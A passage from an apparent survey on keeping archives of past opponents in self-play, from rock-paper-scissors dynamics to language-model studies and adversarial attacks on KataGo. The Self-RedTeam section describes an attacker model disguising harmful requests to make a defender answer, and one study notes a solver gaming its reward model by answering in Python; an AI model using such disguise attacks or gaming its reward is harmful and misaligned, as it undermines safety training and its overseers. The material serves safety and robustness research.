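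The final robots show the same difference. With Generalist, they did better the earlier the stage their opponents came from, across all ten earlier stages. With Archive and Maxsolve*, this held for only the last four stages. With Archive*, it held for the last three for predators and the last five for prey. These results are averages over ten runs, so individual Generalist runs may still have had setbacks.

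Two of Generalist's predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. But Generalist's champions also had weaknesses. A prey could fool another of its predators, though that predator was generally effective, by moving back and forth, which made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot.

Archive* did better than Archive with the same number of steps, which suggests that an archive benefits from variety. The comparison does not show whether using an archive is better than using none, because no run used ordinary coevolution without an archive or Generalist's test. Generalist also differs from the archive methods in several other ways, including its larger population, so its advantage may not come only from the test. Generalist has no separate archive, but a parent can stay in its population for a long time if no copy outperforms it.

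### Why ancestors do not stop a pure cycle

A small model of rock-paper-scissors helps explain why archives may fail to prevent setbacks. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study. It uses the replicator dynamic introduced earlier. Let x be the current shares of rock, paper and scissors, and let a fraction e of all matches be against a fixed archive with shares a. Each agent then faces the mixture y = (1 − e)x + ea, and the share of hand i changes at the rate

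dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy],

where A is the payoff table. The bracket is hand i's average score minus the population's.

The shares stop changing when all three hands score the same, which requires y to be an equal mixture. The population's shares must then be

x* = (1/3 − ea)/(1 − e).

For example, if a fifth of matches are against an archive of only rock, e is 0.2 and x* is about 17% rock, 42% paper and 42% scissors. The share of rock is lower because the archive already supplies some.

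To see whether the population moves towards x*, consider the sum of x*ᵢ log xᵢ over the three hands, which is highest at x* and falls as the population moves away. Its rate of change is

(x* − x)ᵀAy = −(1 − e)(x − x*)ᵀA(x − x*) = 0.

The first step holds because every hand scores zero against an equal mixture. The result is zero because any mixture scores zero against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game, and the same algebra applies to the difference x − x*. The population therefore circles x* forever without getting closer. An archive with equal shares of all three hands only slows the cycle by a fraction e and leaves its centre unchanged.

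The all-rock archive also makes the population worse on average. Over a full cycle, the shares average x*, and scissors earns 0.25 per game against that mixture. Without the archive, the shares would average to the equilibrium. If more than a third of matches are against the all-rock archive, the cycle stops, but only because everyone ends up playing paper. The threshold is the same as in the earlier example, where the latest agent had to supply less than two thirds of the games.

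Now suppose the archive is updated and follows the population with an average delay of T, so that da/dt = (x − a)/T. Near the equilibrium, small circles grow at a rate of about

eTw²/(1 + T²w²), where w = 1/√3.

Here w is the speed of the cycle without an archive, in radians per unit of time. The rate is always positive, so a recent archive makes the cycle wider. When rock is most common, the archive still contains many of the scissors that came before it, and playing against them gives rock a further advantage. The effect is strongest when T is about 1.7, which is about a sixth of a cycle. If a fifth of matches are against such an archive, each cycle is almost 90% wider than the last.

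Weighting the whole history equally slows this growth but does not reverse it. With e again at 0.2, small circles double in width each time the run becomes 16 times as long. Fictitious play does better in this game, but only in the average of its past moves.

Choosing ancestors by their results against the current population can stop the cycle. Suppose the archive has equal numbers of each hand, and the developer uses AlphaStar's prioritized sampling with p = 2, so hands that currently beat the population appear more often. If a fifth of matches are against this archive, small circles shrink to about a sixth of their width on each turn. Unlike recent ancestors, which reward strategies the population already has, opponents that beat the current population reward the strategies it will need next. The method requires up-to-date results and an archive that covers all three hands.

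### When skill also counts

In most games, agents also differ in overall skill. If skill adds the same amount to an agent's score against every opponent, past or current, it spreads at the same speed with or without an archive, while the three styles continue to circle. In practice, a strong agent may beat very old opponents with any style, so those matches have little effect on selection. A population can still leave a cycle by reaching a level of skill where fewer styles compete, as large enough populations did in the spinning-top tests.

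An archive is more useful for skills that an agent can keep while learning others. Suppose that a defence against a particular attack is worth b points whenever an opponent uses the attack, but costs c points in every match. Once the attack disappears from the current population, selection removes the defence. If a share r of the archive still uses the attack, selection keeps the defence as long as

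e × r × b > c.

With b = 0.5, c = 0.01 and a quarter of the archive using the attack, selection keeps the defence only if the archive supplies more than 8% of matches. If the archive supplies 20%, selection keeps the defence as long as more than a tenth of the archived agents use the attack. A hall of fame with equal sampling can therefore stop protecting a skill just because more agents have been added. A developer can prevent this by giving each style a fixed share of the matches.

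The agents must also be able to hold both skills. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, give the example of a robot that dodges left until its opponent learns to follow. If the robot replaces this habit with dodging right, it becomes vulnerable again when the opponent changes, so it needs to add the new move without losing the old one. They point out that a hall of fame can prolong competition but does not directly produce agents that keep their old abilities. Their own method starts with small networks and lets mutations add neurons and connections. In simulated robot duels, it produced much more sophisticated strategies than networks of a fixed size did.

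### What selection needs from an archive

An archive can affect selection only if the old agents still run. Storing their weights is not enough if the game's rules, the simulator or the agents' input format has changed. Miconi and Channon note that natural populations have no archive of this kind, because living things compete only with others alive at the same time. Natural selection therefore rewards improvement against current opponents, which Miconi calls local progress.

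Whoever controls copying must also use the archive results to decide which agents are copied. In the replicator model, e is the archive's share of the score that determines copying, which may be smaller than its share of matches. If 20% of matches are against ancestors but each counts only a quarter as much as a match against a current rival, e is 0.05/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 6%, which is less than the 8% needed to keep the skill in the defence example. If agents spread for reasons unrelated to these matches, e is zero, and the archive can still be used to detect forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

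The results must also differ between candidates. If an ancestor loses to every current agent, or beats them all, its wins and losses give no basis for selecting one agent over another. Miconi and Channon had this problem with two populations, when one became so strong that it won every match and the other began to drift at random. They solved it by playing two members of the same population against a common opponent and comparing their scores, so that a narrow defeat counted as better than a heavy one. The same comparison would make very strong ancestors more useful.

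Where a separate archive is impractical, slower replacement can keep some old strategies in the population. In Miconi and Channon's algorithm, agents play randomly chosen matches, and each agent stays until it has lost N times. A higher N keeps agents for longer but leaves less room for new ones. Even a strong agent eventually loses N times, so Miconi and Channon suggest counting only recent defeats. Slower replacement still protects only strategies that can survive against the current population, whereas an archive can keep one that has died out.

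## Archives of past language-model agents

A developer can store three kinds of opponent from a language-model agent for later agents to play against. The first is checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and correspond to the snapshots in earlier sections. The second is any programs the model wrote to play the game. The third is single moves, such as prompts that once led the model to give a harmful answer.

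Checkpoints take a lot of storage to keep and a lot of computation to play against. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, almost 2,000 times as much as one of Heinrich and Silver's Hold'em networks, and each of its moves requires running the whole model. A program takes up a few kilobytes and plays without calling the model again. A stored prompt uses even fewer resources, but it cannot react to an answer, so it can replace an old attacker only in exchanges where each side sends one message.

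Only two of the six studies discussed here compare training against many past opponents with training against the latest one alone, and both store programs.

### Programs that play rock-paper-scissors

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the PSRO loop but had a language model write each new agent as a Python program. In each of 20 rounds, the model received the rules of the game and either the source code of some stored opponents or a description of how they play. In the simplest version, the model made one attempt per round. In another, called linear refinement, it could rewrite a losing program up to ten times after seeing its score. A third version used AlphaEvolve to search through many variants.

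The main test was rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws. Random play is an equilibrium but wins nothing from predictable opponents, so a good program looks for patterns in its opponent's throws. After the last round, Hennes and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of the archive and played it against the 43 tournament programs that Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues had used, none of which were in the archive. The overall score is the mixture's average winnings per match minus its loss to the opponent that beat it most heavily.

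A prompt has limited room, so the researchers compared two ways of choosing which opponents to show. One showed only opponents whose equilibrium weight passed a threshold. The other always showed the five with the highest weights, even if some were close to zero. The next table gives the overall scores, averaged over five runs.

| Writing method | Opponents shown as | Top five opponents | Only those above the threshold |
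|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement | code | 122 ± 10 | −126 ± 102 |
| One attempt | code | 31 ± 51 | 7 ± 45 |
| One attempt | description | 56 ± 40 | 47 ± 49 |
| Linear refinement | description | −44 ± 106 | −26 ± 54 |

Showing five opponents gave a higher score in three of the four comparisons, but only the difference in the first row is large compared with the errors. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest successful program, so the threshold leaves a single opponent in the prompt and the model writes a narrow reply to it. They call this explanation plausible but unproven. The same could happen with the first four snapshots in the earlier example, because their equilibrium contains only snapshot 4.

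Linear refinement always scored a new program by its result against the equilibrium mixture, so the extra opponents helped only because the model could read about them. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has to play an old opponent to learn about it, whereas a language model can also learn from its code. Including opponents that the equilibrium leaves out therefore takes little extra computation.

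How much of the archive to show the model depends on the format. With descriptions, both writing methods scored higher when the researchers applied no filter, with 68 for linear refinement and 64 for one attempt. With source code, both did better with only five opponents. A long list of programs may be too much for the model to analyse at once, as the researchers suggest for the one-attempt version.

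In another test, the model saw no opponents. The resulting mixture won 135 per match on average but lost 614 to its toughest opponent, for an overall score of −479. This shows that the model needs to see opponents, but not that it needs to see old ones. The right control would show the model only its latest program, as in naive self-play. If the researchers' explanation is correct, the threshold often limited the model to that program, but nothing ensured that only one opponent passed the threshold each round.

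Hennes and colleagues also tested the method on 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. Against a near-equilibrium player, the one-attempt version lost 19.6 per match, linear refinement lost 9.8, and AlphaEvolve lost 4.4. PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4. The three language-model versions used the same loop and archive rules, so a better search for replies made a large difference on its own.

Stored programs are more practical than stored networks because a developer can read them to find out what an old opponent does, and they take less compute to run. A language model that chose every throw itself would need 1,000 calls per match. The researchers acknowledge that the model had probably learned about rock-paper-scissors strategies before the experiment began, which is one reason for caution.

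### Long and short histories in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* stores programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a memory of about 8,000 cells, and each is written to crash the others while it keeps running. They can overwrite one another's instructions and their own. The researchers first had a language model evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Each of these specialists beat or drew with only 28% of the human warriors on average, but together they beat or drew with 96%.

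The full method aims for a single warrior that can handle many opponents, and it uses no payoff table or meta-strategy. In each round, the language model writes and edits candidates, which fight several earlier champions at once in the same memory. The surviving warriors share points equally at every moment, so a candidate gains by outliving the others. The best candidate becomes the new champion and is never changed.

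The researchers ran the method from 96 human-written warriors and varied K, the number of recent champions each new warrior had to face. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the total number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%.

With K = 1, a new warrior faces only the latest champion, as in naive self-play. For every value of K, including K = 1, later champions beat or drew with a larger share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not trained against. A longer history reduced cycling, but progress against these outside opponents did not depend on it.

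Every run began each round's search from all its earlier champions, so even with K = 1 the model could edit an old warrior instead of rediscovering its strategy. This is therefore not quite a comparison with having no archive. Runs that discarded the old champions completely might have cycled more or improved less.

The 77% figure also comes from matches among a run's own champions. The search with K = 10 had selected these champions for beating one another, so the tests against human-written warriors are better evidence of general strength.

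As more champions joined the archive, each new one had less influence on the next round, and the champions' behaviour changed more slowly. Miconi and Channon call this ossification, although here the champions kept improving on average. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in their results against human-written warriors, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If it is stronger in other games, independent training runs will be less useful as a source of held-out opponents, and developers will need opponents from elsewhere.

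### Archives on both sides of a routing problem

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, come closest to isolating the effect of an archive. They used PSRO to improve programs for planning problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. One archive holds solvers, which guide the search for a short tour. The other holds generators, which produce sets of cities that the solvers find difficult. The result of solver s on problem x is

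gap(s, x) = (V(s, x) − v*(x)) / v*(x),

where V(s, x) is the length of the solver's tour and v*(x) is the length of a reference tour, usually the shortest possible. Solvers try to make the average gap small, and generators try to make it large. In each of eight rounds, the method computes the equilibrium between the two archives, and a language model writes a new solver and a new generator against the other side's mixture.

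For comparison, the researchers tested a version that kept only the latest program in each archive and two versions that trained solvers without an opponent. One of these two used cities placed uniformly at random, and the other used a fixed mixture of five layouts, such as clusters and rings. All four versions used the same method to search for programs. The next table shows the average gap on standard test problems of different sizes and on new problems with 100 randomly placed cities.

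| Training problems | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | 100 random cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cities only | 0.77% | 1.99% | 3.40% | 4.20% | 0.27% |
| Fixed mixture of layouts | 0.44% | 1.17% | 2.03% | 3.66% | 0.28% |
| Latest generator only | 0.30% | 1.06% | 2.22% | 3.50% | 0.22% |
| Archive of generators | 0.23% | 0.67% | 1.73% | 2.82% | 0.06% |

The version with archives had the smallest gap in every column. Training against the latest generator alone gave 87% of the archives' improvement over random cities on problems with up to 200 cities, but only 51% on problems with more than 1,000. The fixed mixture of layouts did better than the latest generator on problems with 501 to 1,000 cities, so variety is useful even when it does not come from an opponent.

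Ke and colleagues report another set of results for the archive version, and the two sets differ by up to 0.30 percentage points. In every column, the archive's advantage over the latest generator is larger than this difference between the sets. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the advantage, although two sets are too few to measure the variation properly.

Limiting each archive to one program removes both the old programs and the equilibrium mixture, so the table does not show whether an equally weighted archive would have worked as well. The archive version also has to test programs against more opponents. Ke and colleagues compared it at equal running time only with training on random cities, and the gaps on the largest problems were 3.99% for the archive and 4.20% for random cities. At equal running time, the archive's advantage over the latest-generator version could be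 smaller than the table shows.

The researchers also always drew some training problems from the original random generator. When its minimum share was very small, the solvers could overfit to the newer generators and training became unstable. A very large share reduced the benefit of training against an opponent. The minimum share that Lanctot and colleagues gave every agent in PSRO has a similar purpose.

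### What the study of opponent choice compared

In these three studies, the language model's weights stay fixed while its programs change. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, instead trained the model itself. They asked which opponent teaches a language model most and concluded that self-play works best. Their method, SCO-PAL, has three stages:

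1. The model plays 1,000 games against the chosen opponent in each of six games, including Connect Four, Liar's Dice and Kuhn poker.
2. For each action in each situation, the researchers calculate the share of games containing it that the model went on to win.
3. The model trains to imitate actions with a win rate above 50%, then trains further to prefer these actions to the rest.

The researchers compared eight training opponents: a random player, the model itself, and a tree-search program at six strengths, from 5 to 1,000 simulations per move. After training, each version of the model played the random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-play raised the average win rate the most, from 32% to 50%.

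Self-play also provided the most varied data and the most even balance between good and bad actions. Before training, the model won 57% of its games against the random player, but its win rate against the search program fell from 35% at the lowest strength to 5% at the highest, so games against a very strong opponent provided few successful actions to imitate. The number of examples was not the main reason for self-play's advantage, because repeating the data from games against the weakest search program to match the amount from self-play made the model worse.

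None of the eight opponents was a past version of the model, so the result gives no evidence about whether an archive would be better than self-play. The comparison also involved only one round of training, with a copy of the untrained model as the opponent, so the model had no time to cycle through strategies or forget an earlier one.

A follow-up experiment did use checkpoints. The model trained against itself in the first round, against the original model in the second, and against the first trained version in the third. Its average performance rose at first but fell slightly in the third round. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting from repeated training, which may have narrowed the model's range of strategies. Forgetting could also have contributed, since each new version faced only its immediate predecessor. Testing this would have required repeating the third round with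 both earlier versions as opponents, then testing all the models against one another.

### A model that writes its own tasks

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model play two roles. As the challenger, it writes an instruction. As the solver, it answers the instruction, and a separate reward model scores the answer. For each instruction q, the solver writes several answers, whose average reward is V(q). The solver learns from how far each answer's reward is above or below V(q). The challenger's learning signal is

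A(q) = V̄ − V(q),

where V̄ is the average of V(q) over all the instructions in the batch. The challenger therefore learns to write instructions that the solver currently answers badly.

The model always plays its current self rather than past versions. The method does keep the original model, and a penalty for departing from it discourages the challenger from writing meaningless text. In some runs, the game still degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the solver learned to answer most questions in Python code, whether or not this helped.

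Kuba and colleagues solved this by also using the original model, kept frozen, as a judge. It scores each instruction and answer on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and the answer useful, and this score counts towards the reward in both roles. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both roles gain from a clear instruction with a useful answer. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, so the frozen model helped keep training stable even though it never acted as an opponent.

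GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the original model's on a standard set of instructions. The model trained with this extra quality reward won 40.6% of comparisons, and a model trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. The original would win about a third of comparisons with itself, since wins, losses and ties would be equally common. Kuba and colleagues then continued training the Alpaca-trained model with self-play. Its win rate rose to 43.1% with the quality reward but fell to 40.0% without it.

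The method did less well at keeping instructions varied. The challenger tended to produce orderly, structured instructions, and the model got worse at one group of test questions written in the style of ordinary chatbot users. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of instructions caused this. Storing instructions from earlier challengers might help, because the solver would still have to answer types of question that the current challenger no longer produces, but the researchers did not test this.

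### Live attackers and stored attacks

Safety training offers a natural use for an archive, because developers often collect prompts that defeat a model and then train the model to handle them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, replaced this cycle with continuous self-play. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender:

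1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious.
2. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. Other models judge whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender gains by avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gains when the defender fails.

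The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. Both roles learn simultaneously from newly generated exchanges, so the attacker always faces the current defender. Training does not reuse past defenders or past attacks as opponents.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game, in which the reward is negative for unsafe answers and zero for a plain refusal. The defender can always refuse, so its expected reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. At equilibrium, the attacker also cannot push the reward below that level by changing its prompt. Every answer must therefore be safe, at least as scored by the reward model.

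The theorem applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult in practice. Training against only the current opponent does not ensure an equilibrium, as naive self-play in rock-paper-scissors shows. The guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO apply to mixtures of stored agents, but Self-RedTeam does not keep past agents.

An attacker that trained against a changing defender produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity of meaning, than those of an attacker that trained against a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed defender increasingly relied on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. This is a good reason not to train an attacker against a single frozen model, but it is not evidence against using a larger archive, since an attack that works on one stored defender may fail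 on others.

The researchers also compared Self-RedTeam, which trains a defender against a live attacker, with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, the simplest kind of stored-attack archive. Self-RedTeam was substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks, but a developer could use both methods. If the live attacker abandons a trick, the defender stops practising against it and may lose the defence. Mixing successful old attacks into training would keep up that practice with little extra work. Testing this would require training a third defender against both the live attacker and the attacks it had used earlier in the run.

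### How much of this evidence concerns archives

The next table shows which studies kept past opponents and whether they tested what happens without them.

| Study | Language model | Past opponents kept | Compared with latest opponent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Programs | Yes, on the travelling salesman problem |
| *Digital Red Queen* | GPT-4.1 mini | Programs | Yes, but old champions still helped start each search |
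| Hennes and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2, 7 billion weights | One earlier checkpoint at a time, in the follow-up only | No |
| Kuba and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | None | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, 3 to 14 billion weights | None | No |

These studies therefore include two relevant comparisons, one of which only partly removes the archive. Both concern programs written by a model whose weights never changed. None of the studies compares an archive of checkpoints with the latest checkpoint alone when the language model itself is trained, even at 3 billion weights.

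Researchers could test this fairly simply by training copies of one small model for the same number of games, some against only the latest checkpoint and others against an equal mixture of the latest and older ones. Training would have to continue well beyond three rounds, since the shortest cycle takes three versions. They could then measure each model's lowest win rate against its past versions, and train a fresh opponent against each final model to see whether the archive had also made it harder to exploit.

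## Strategies that no archived agent has played

If an archive contains only rock and paper, paper wins every game, has the higher Elo rating and gets all the weight in the equilibrium. There are no cycles, because a cycle needs at least three agents. These results would be the same if scissors did not exist, so they cannot show whether paper is the best strategy in the game or only the best one tried so far.

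Balduzzi and colleagues use this example to make the general point that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle the developer has seen only in part. Rock is the only hand that beats scissors, even though it looks useless here. Keeping rock is a sensible precaution, but it does not add scissors to the archive.

In rock-paper-scissors, any search for a best response to paper finds scissors at once. In a complex game, a missing strategy may work only after thousands of correct actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it does worse because it does not yet know how to use them, and random variation is very unlikely to produce a whole game of good air play. AlphaStar's developers therefore relied on human games. In their short experiments, an agent trained without human data played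 half of its games against past versions, but these could not supply strategies that it had never found, and it reached a test Elo of only 149. The game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418, and an agent that only imitated people scored 936.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

The clearest evidence comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

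The researchers froze KataGo and trained an attacker from random weights, using only the attacker's own moves as training data. When the attacker searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the weights. The researchers started the attacker against early checkpoints of KataGo so that it could sometimes win, moved on to later ones, and then increased KataGo's search. KataGo's developers publish its entire training history, so in this case an archive of past agents helped the attacker.

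The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then allowed KataGo to pass only when passing could not change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another attacker against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

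| KataGo's visits per move | Pass restriction | Games | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 96% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

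Yet amateurs beat the attacker. Because the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats even professionals, the attacker, KataGo and amateurs form a cycle, although KataGo is far stronger than the other two in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. The theory could still hold closer to perfect play, but a developer cannot assume that a superhuman agent is free of such cycles.

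KataGo did not train against an archive of frozen opponents, so these results do not directly show that archives fail. But its old checkpoints would have taught it to resist the ring attack only if some of them had played it. That is unlikely, because each checkpoint learned to beat opponents almost identical to itself, and this training would have eliminated a style that loses to amateurs. The ring attacker did much worse against one very early checkpoint than against later ones, but practising against that checkpoint would not have helped much, because an opponent that can resist an attack does not necessarily use it.

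### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent and added positions found by online players. The stored positions worked like the archives of harmful prompts described in the previous section. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version trained this way. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

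Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether repeated rounds of this contest would eventually exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original ring attacker and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the attacker levels off.
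2. Train the attacker further against the new KataGo, until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

KataGo played only the latest attacker in each round, but its training data included games from all earlier rounds. These games served as a memory of past attackers, much as an agent in neural fictitious self-play has a memory of its own past play. The final version beat all attackers it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. The next table shows what happened when Tseng and colleagues trained attackers against this and other defended programs.

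| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored positions, December 2023 version | Earlier ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Stored positions, December 2023 version | New attacker with a different strategy | 512 | 91% |
| Stored positions, May 2024 version | Earlier ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
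| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Original ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

All the versions trained on stored positions or in the nine rounds are superhuman at 512 visits or more, but every defence failed against at least one new attacker. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the version trained in the nine rounds, with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. The nine rounds did give some protection, since this attacker made little progress at 4,096 visits, whereas the original ring attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visits.

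The nine rounds produced a narrow set of opponents. Each attacker continued from the previous one, and all of them used rings, which differed only in their size, their position, and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against all of the attacks about equally well, but KataGo did not generalize from one to the next. An archive of attackers can therefore have the same limit as an archive of ancestors: it covers only the strategies its own line has tried.

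Adding more attackers also takes a lot of computation. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computation. They propose looking for faster ways to generate varied attackers, or using methods such as PSRO to discover attacks during training. Their experiments did not include PSRO or a league.

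### What people found in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

The success of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five against people is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's anonymous games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The final rating came from only 30 games for each race, and the researchers cut short an earlier test when the agent lost its anonymity.

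Berner and colleagues let the public play OpenAI Five repeatedly to find out whether creative or unusual play could exploit the agent consistently. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, or attacking different parts of the map at once instead of gathering for a single fight. Those wins made up almost a quarter of OpenAI Five's 42 defeats. Luck is an implausible explanation, because a team with a 10% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row once in 10 billion attempts.

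According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI Five's developers had switched learning off, so it could not adapt to the strategy during the event. It relied heavily on large group fights. If its past versions did too, they would have given it little practice against a team that avoided such fights.

However, the exploit was not easy to copy. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted by GamesBeat, said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-written game programs. Split-pushing may have needed a skilled team, but KataGo's ring attacker wins despite playing Go badly. The public event lasted only four days, whereas people had used KataGo for years before anyone is known to have exploited its weakness.

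### Other sources of opponents

**Exploiters** can supply players like KataGo's ring attacker, which an archive of ancestors would almost certainly lack because each ancestor had to do well against the opponents of its own time. But exploiters can also settle on poor solutions. The attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, while the ninth attacker beat every version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had settled on poor solutions, and that the versions of KataGo they trained against were no more robust than the last version.

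**Deliberate diversity** gives agents a reason to try strategies that do not yet win more often. Its value depends on how the developer measures it. Balduzzi and colleagues define the effective diversity of a population as

d = Σ pᵢpⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0), summed over all pairs of agents,

where p is the equilibrium mixture and φ is again the win rate minus one half. With rock, paper and scissors, three of the nine terms equal 1/9 × 1/2 and the rest are zero, so d is 1/6. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is all paper and d is zero. A low score can thus mean that the game has one best strategy or that training has missed the others. This measure also gives no credit to an agent that loses in a new way, which avoids filling the archive with weak players but could discard the beginnings of a useful strategy.

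Developers can instead vary the situations that an agent faces. Samvelyan describes a search for weaknesses in a trained football agent that divides the pitch into 160 cells. For each cell and each of several reference agents, the search keeps the starting situation in which the trained agent does worst compared with that reference agent. It then makes small changes to the stored situations and keeps any that are worse for the trained agent. The search therefore covers the whole pitch instead of returning to one known weakness. It may still miss weaknesses that the trained agent shares with the reference agents.

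Fresh starts can lead training to strategies that its current line would never reach. The Go experiments suggest that they help attackers more than defenders. Tseng and colleagues started two attackers from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. One rediscovered it, but the other found a new strategy, in which KataGo gives up two stones for a recapture that turns out to be impossible. The attackers that continued from later checkpoints all produced variations on the ring attack. Two attackers are too few to establish a rule, and they trained against different versions of KataGo.

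Tseng and colleagues trained a separate Go program from scratch through self-play, using a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and it was still vulnerable to ring attacks. So were several other Go programs built by different teams. Even if all these programs had been in one archive, they might not have given one another any practice against the attack. The researchers suspect that self-play itself is the common cause, though they do not rule out a more general limitation of neural networks.

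Starting again also produced a stronger agent in the OpenAI Five project. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of their training system, using about 20% of the original computation. It won more than 98% of games against the old agent, which had stopped improving at a lower level. But this comparison measures strength, not exploitability, and the new agent also benefited from settings worked out during the first run. AlphaStar's exploiters don't test the effect of new initial weights either, because they all restart from the same imitation agents.

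**Outside opponents**, such as people or programs trained by a different method, can bring in new strategies. Online players contributed ring positions to KataGo's training. A Go expert on the research team won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone else, but he had learned the strategy by studying a trained attacker's games. People can adapt a known attack or find a weakness that their own experience suggests, and automated attackers can find weaknesses that people would not think to look for.

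### How to tell that an archive is too narrow

A developer can test whether an archive is too narrow by comparing the agent's results against stored opponents with its results against new attackers. A fixed set of held-out opponents helps but is not enough. Later versions of KataGo had near-perfect results against the original ring attacker, which would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved if that attacker had been the only held-out opponent. The new attackers have to train against the finished agent. They should have no access to the archive, start from different weights and each get the same amount of computation. The developer then compares the best attacker's win rate with that of the strongest stored opponent, and repeats the test with new attackers after the archive has grown.

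The archive is too narrow if stored opponents almost never win but new attackers often do. In the nine-round experiment, the stored attackers won a few percent of games and the separately trained one won 81% at 512 visits. The amount of training that attackers need is equally informative. At 256 visits, the separate attacker was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original attacker had needed more than that to exploit the undefended KataGo, so the nine rounds had not increased the training needed for a successful attack at that level of search. They had increased it at 4,096 visits, so the test should cover every setting in which the developer plans to use the agent.

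Looking at how the new attackers win helps the developer decide what to add. If they win with a variation on a stored strategy, the agent has learned particular examples but not the general defence, so it needs more varied examples or a change to its network or training. If they win with a completely different strategy, like the one in which KataGo gives away two stones, more examples of rings are unlikely to help.

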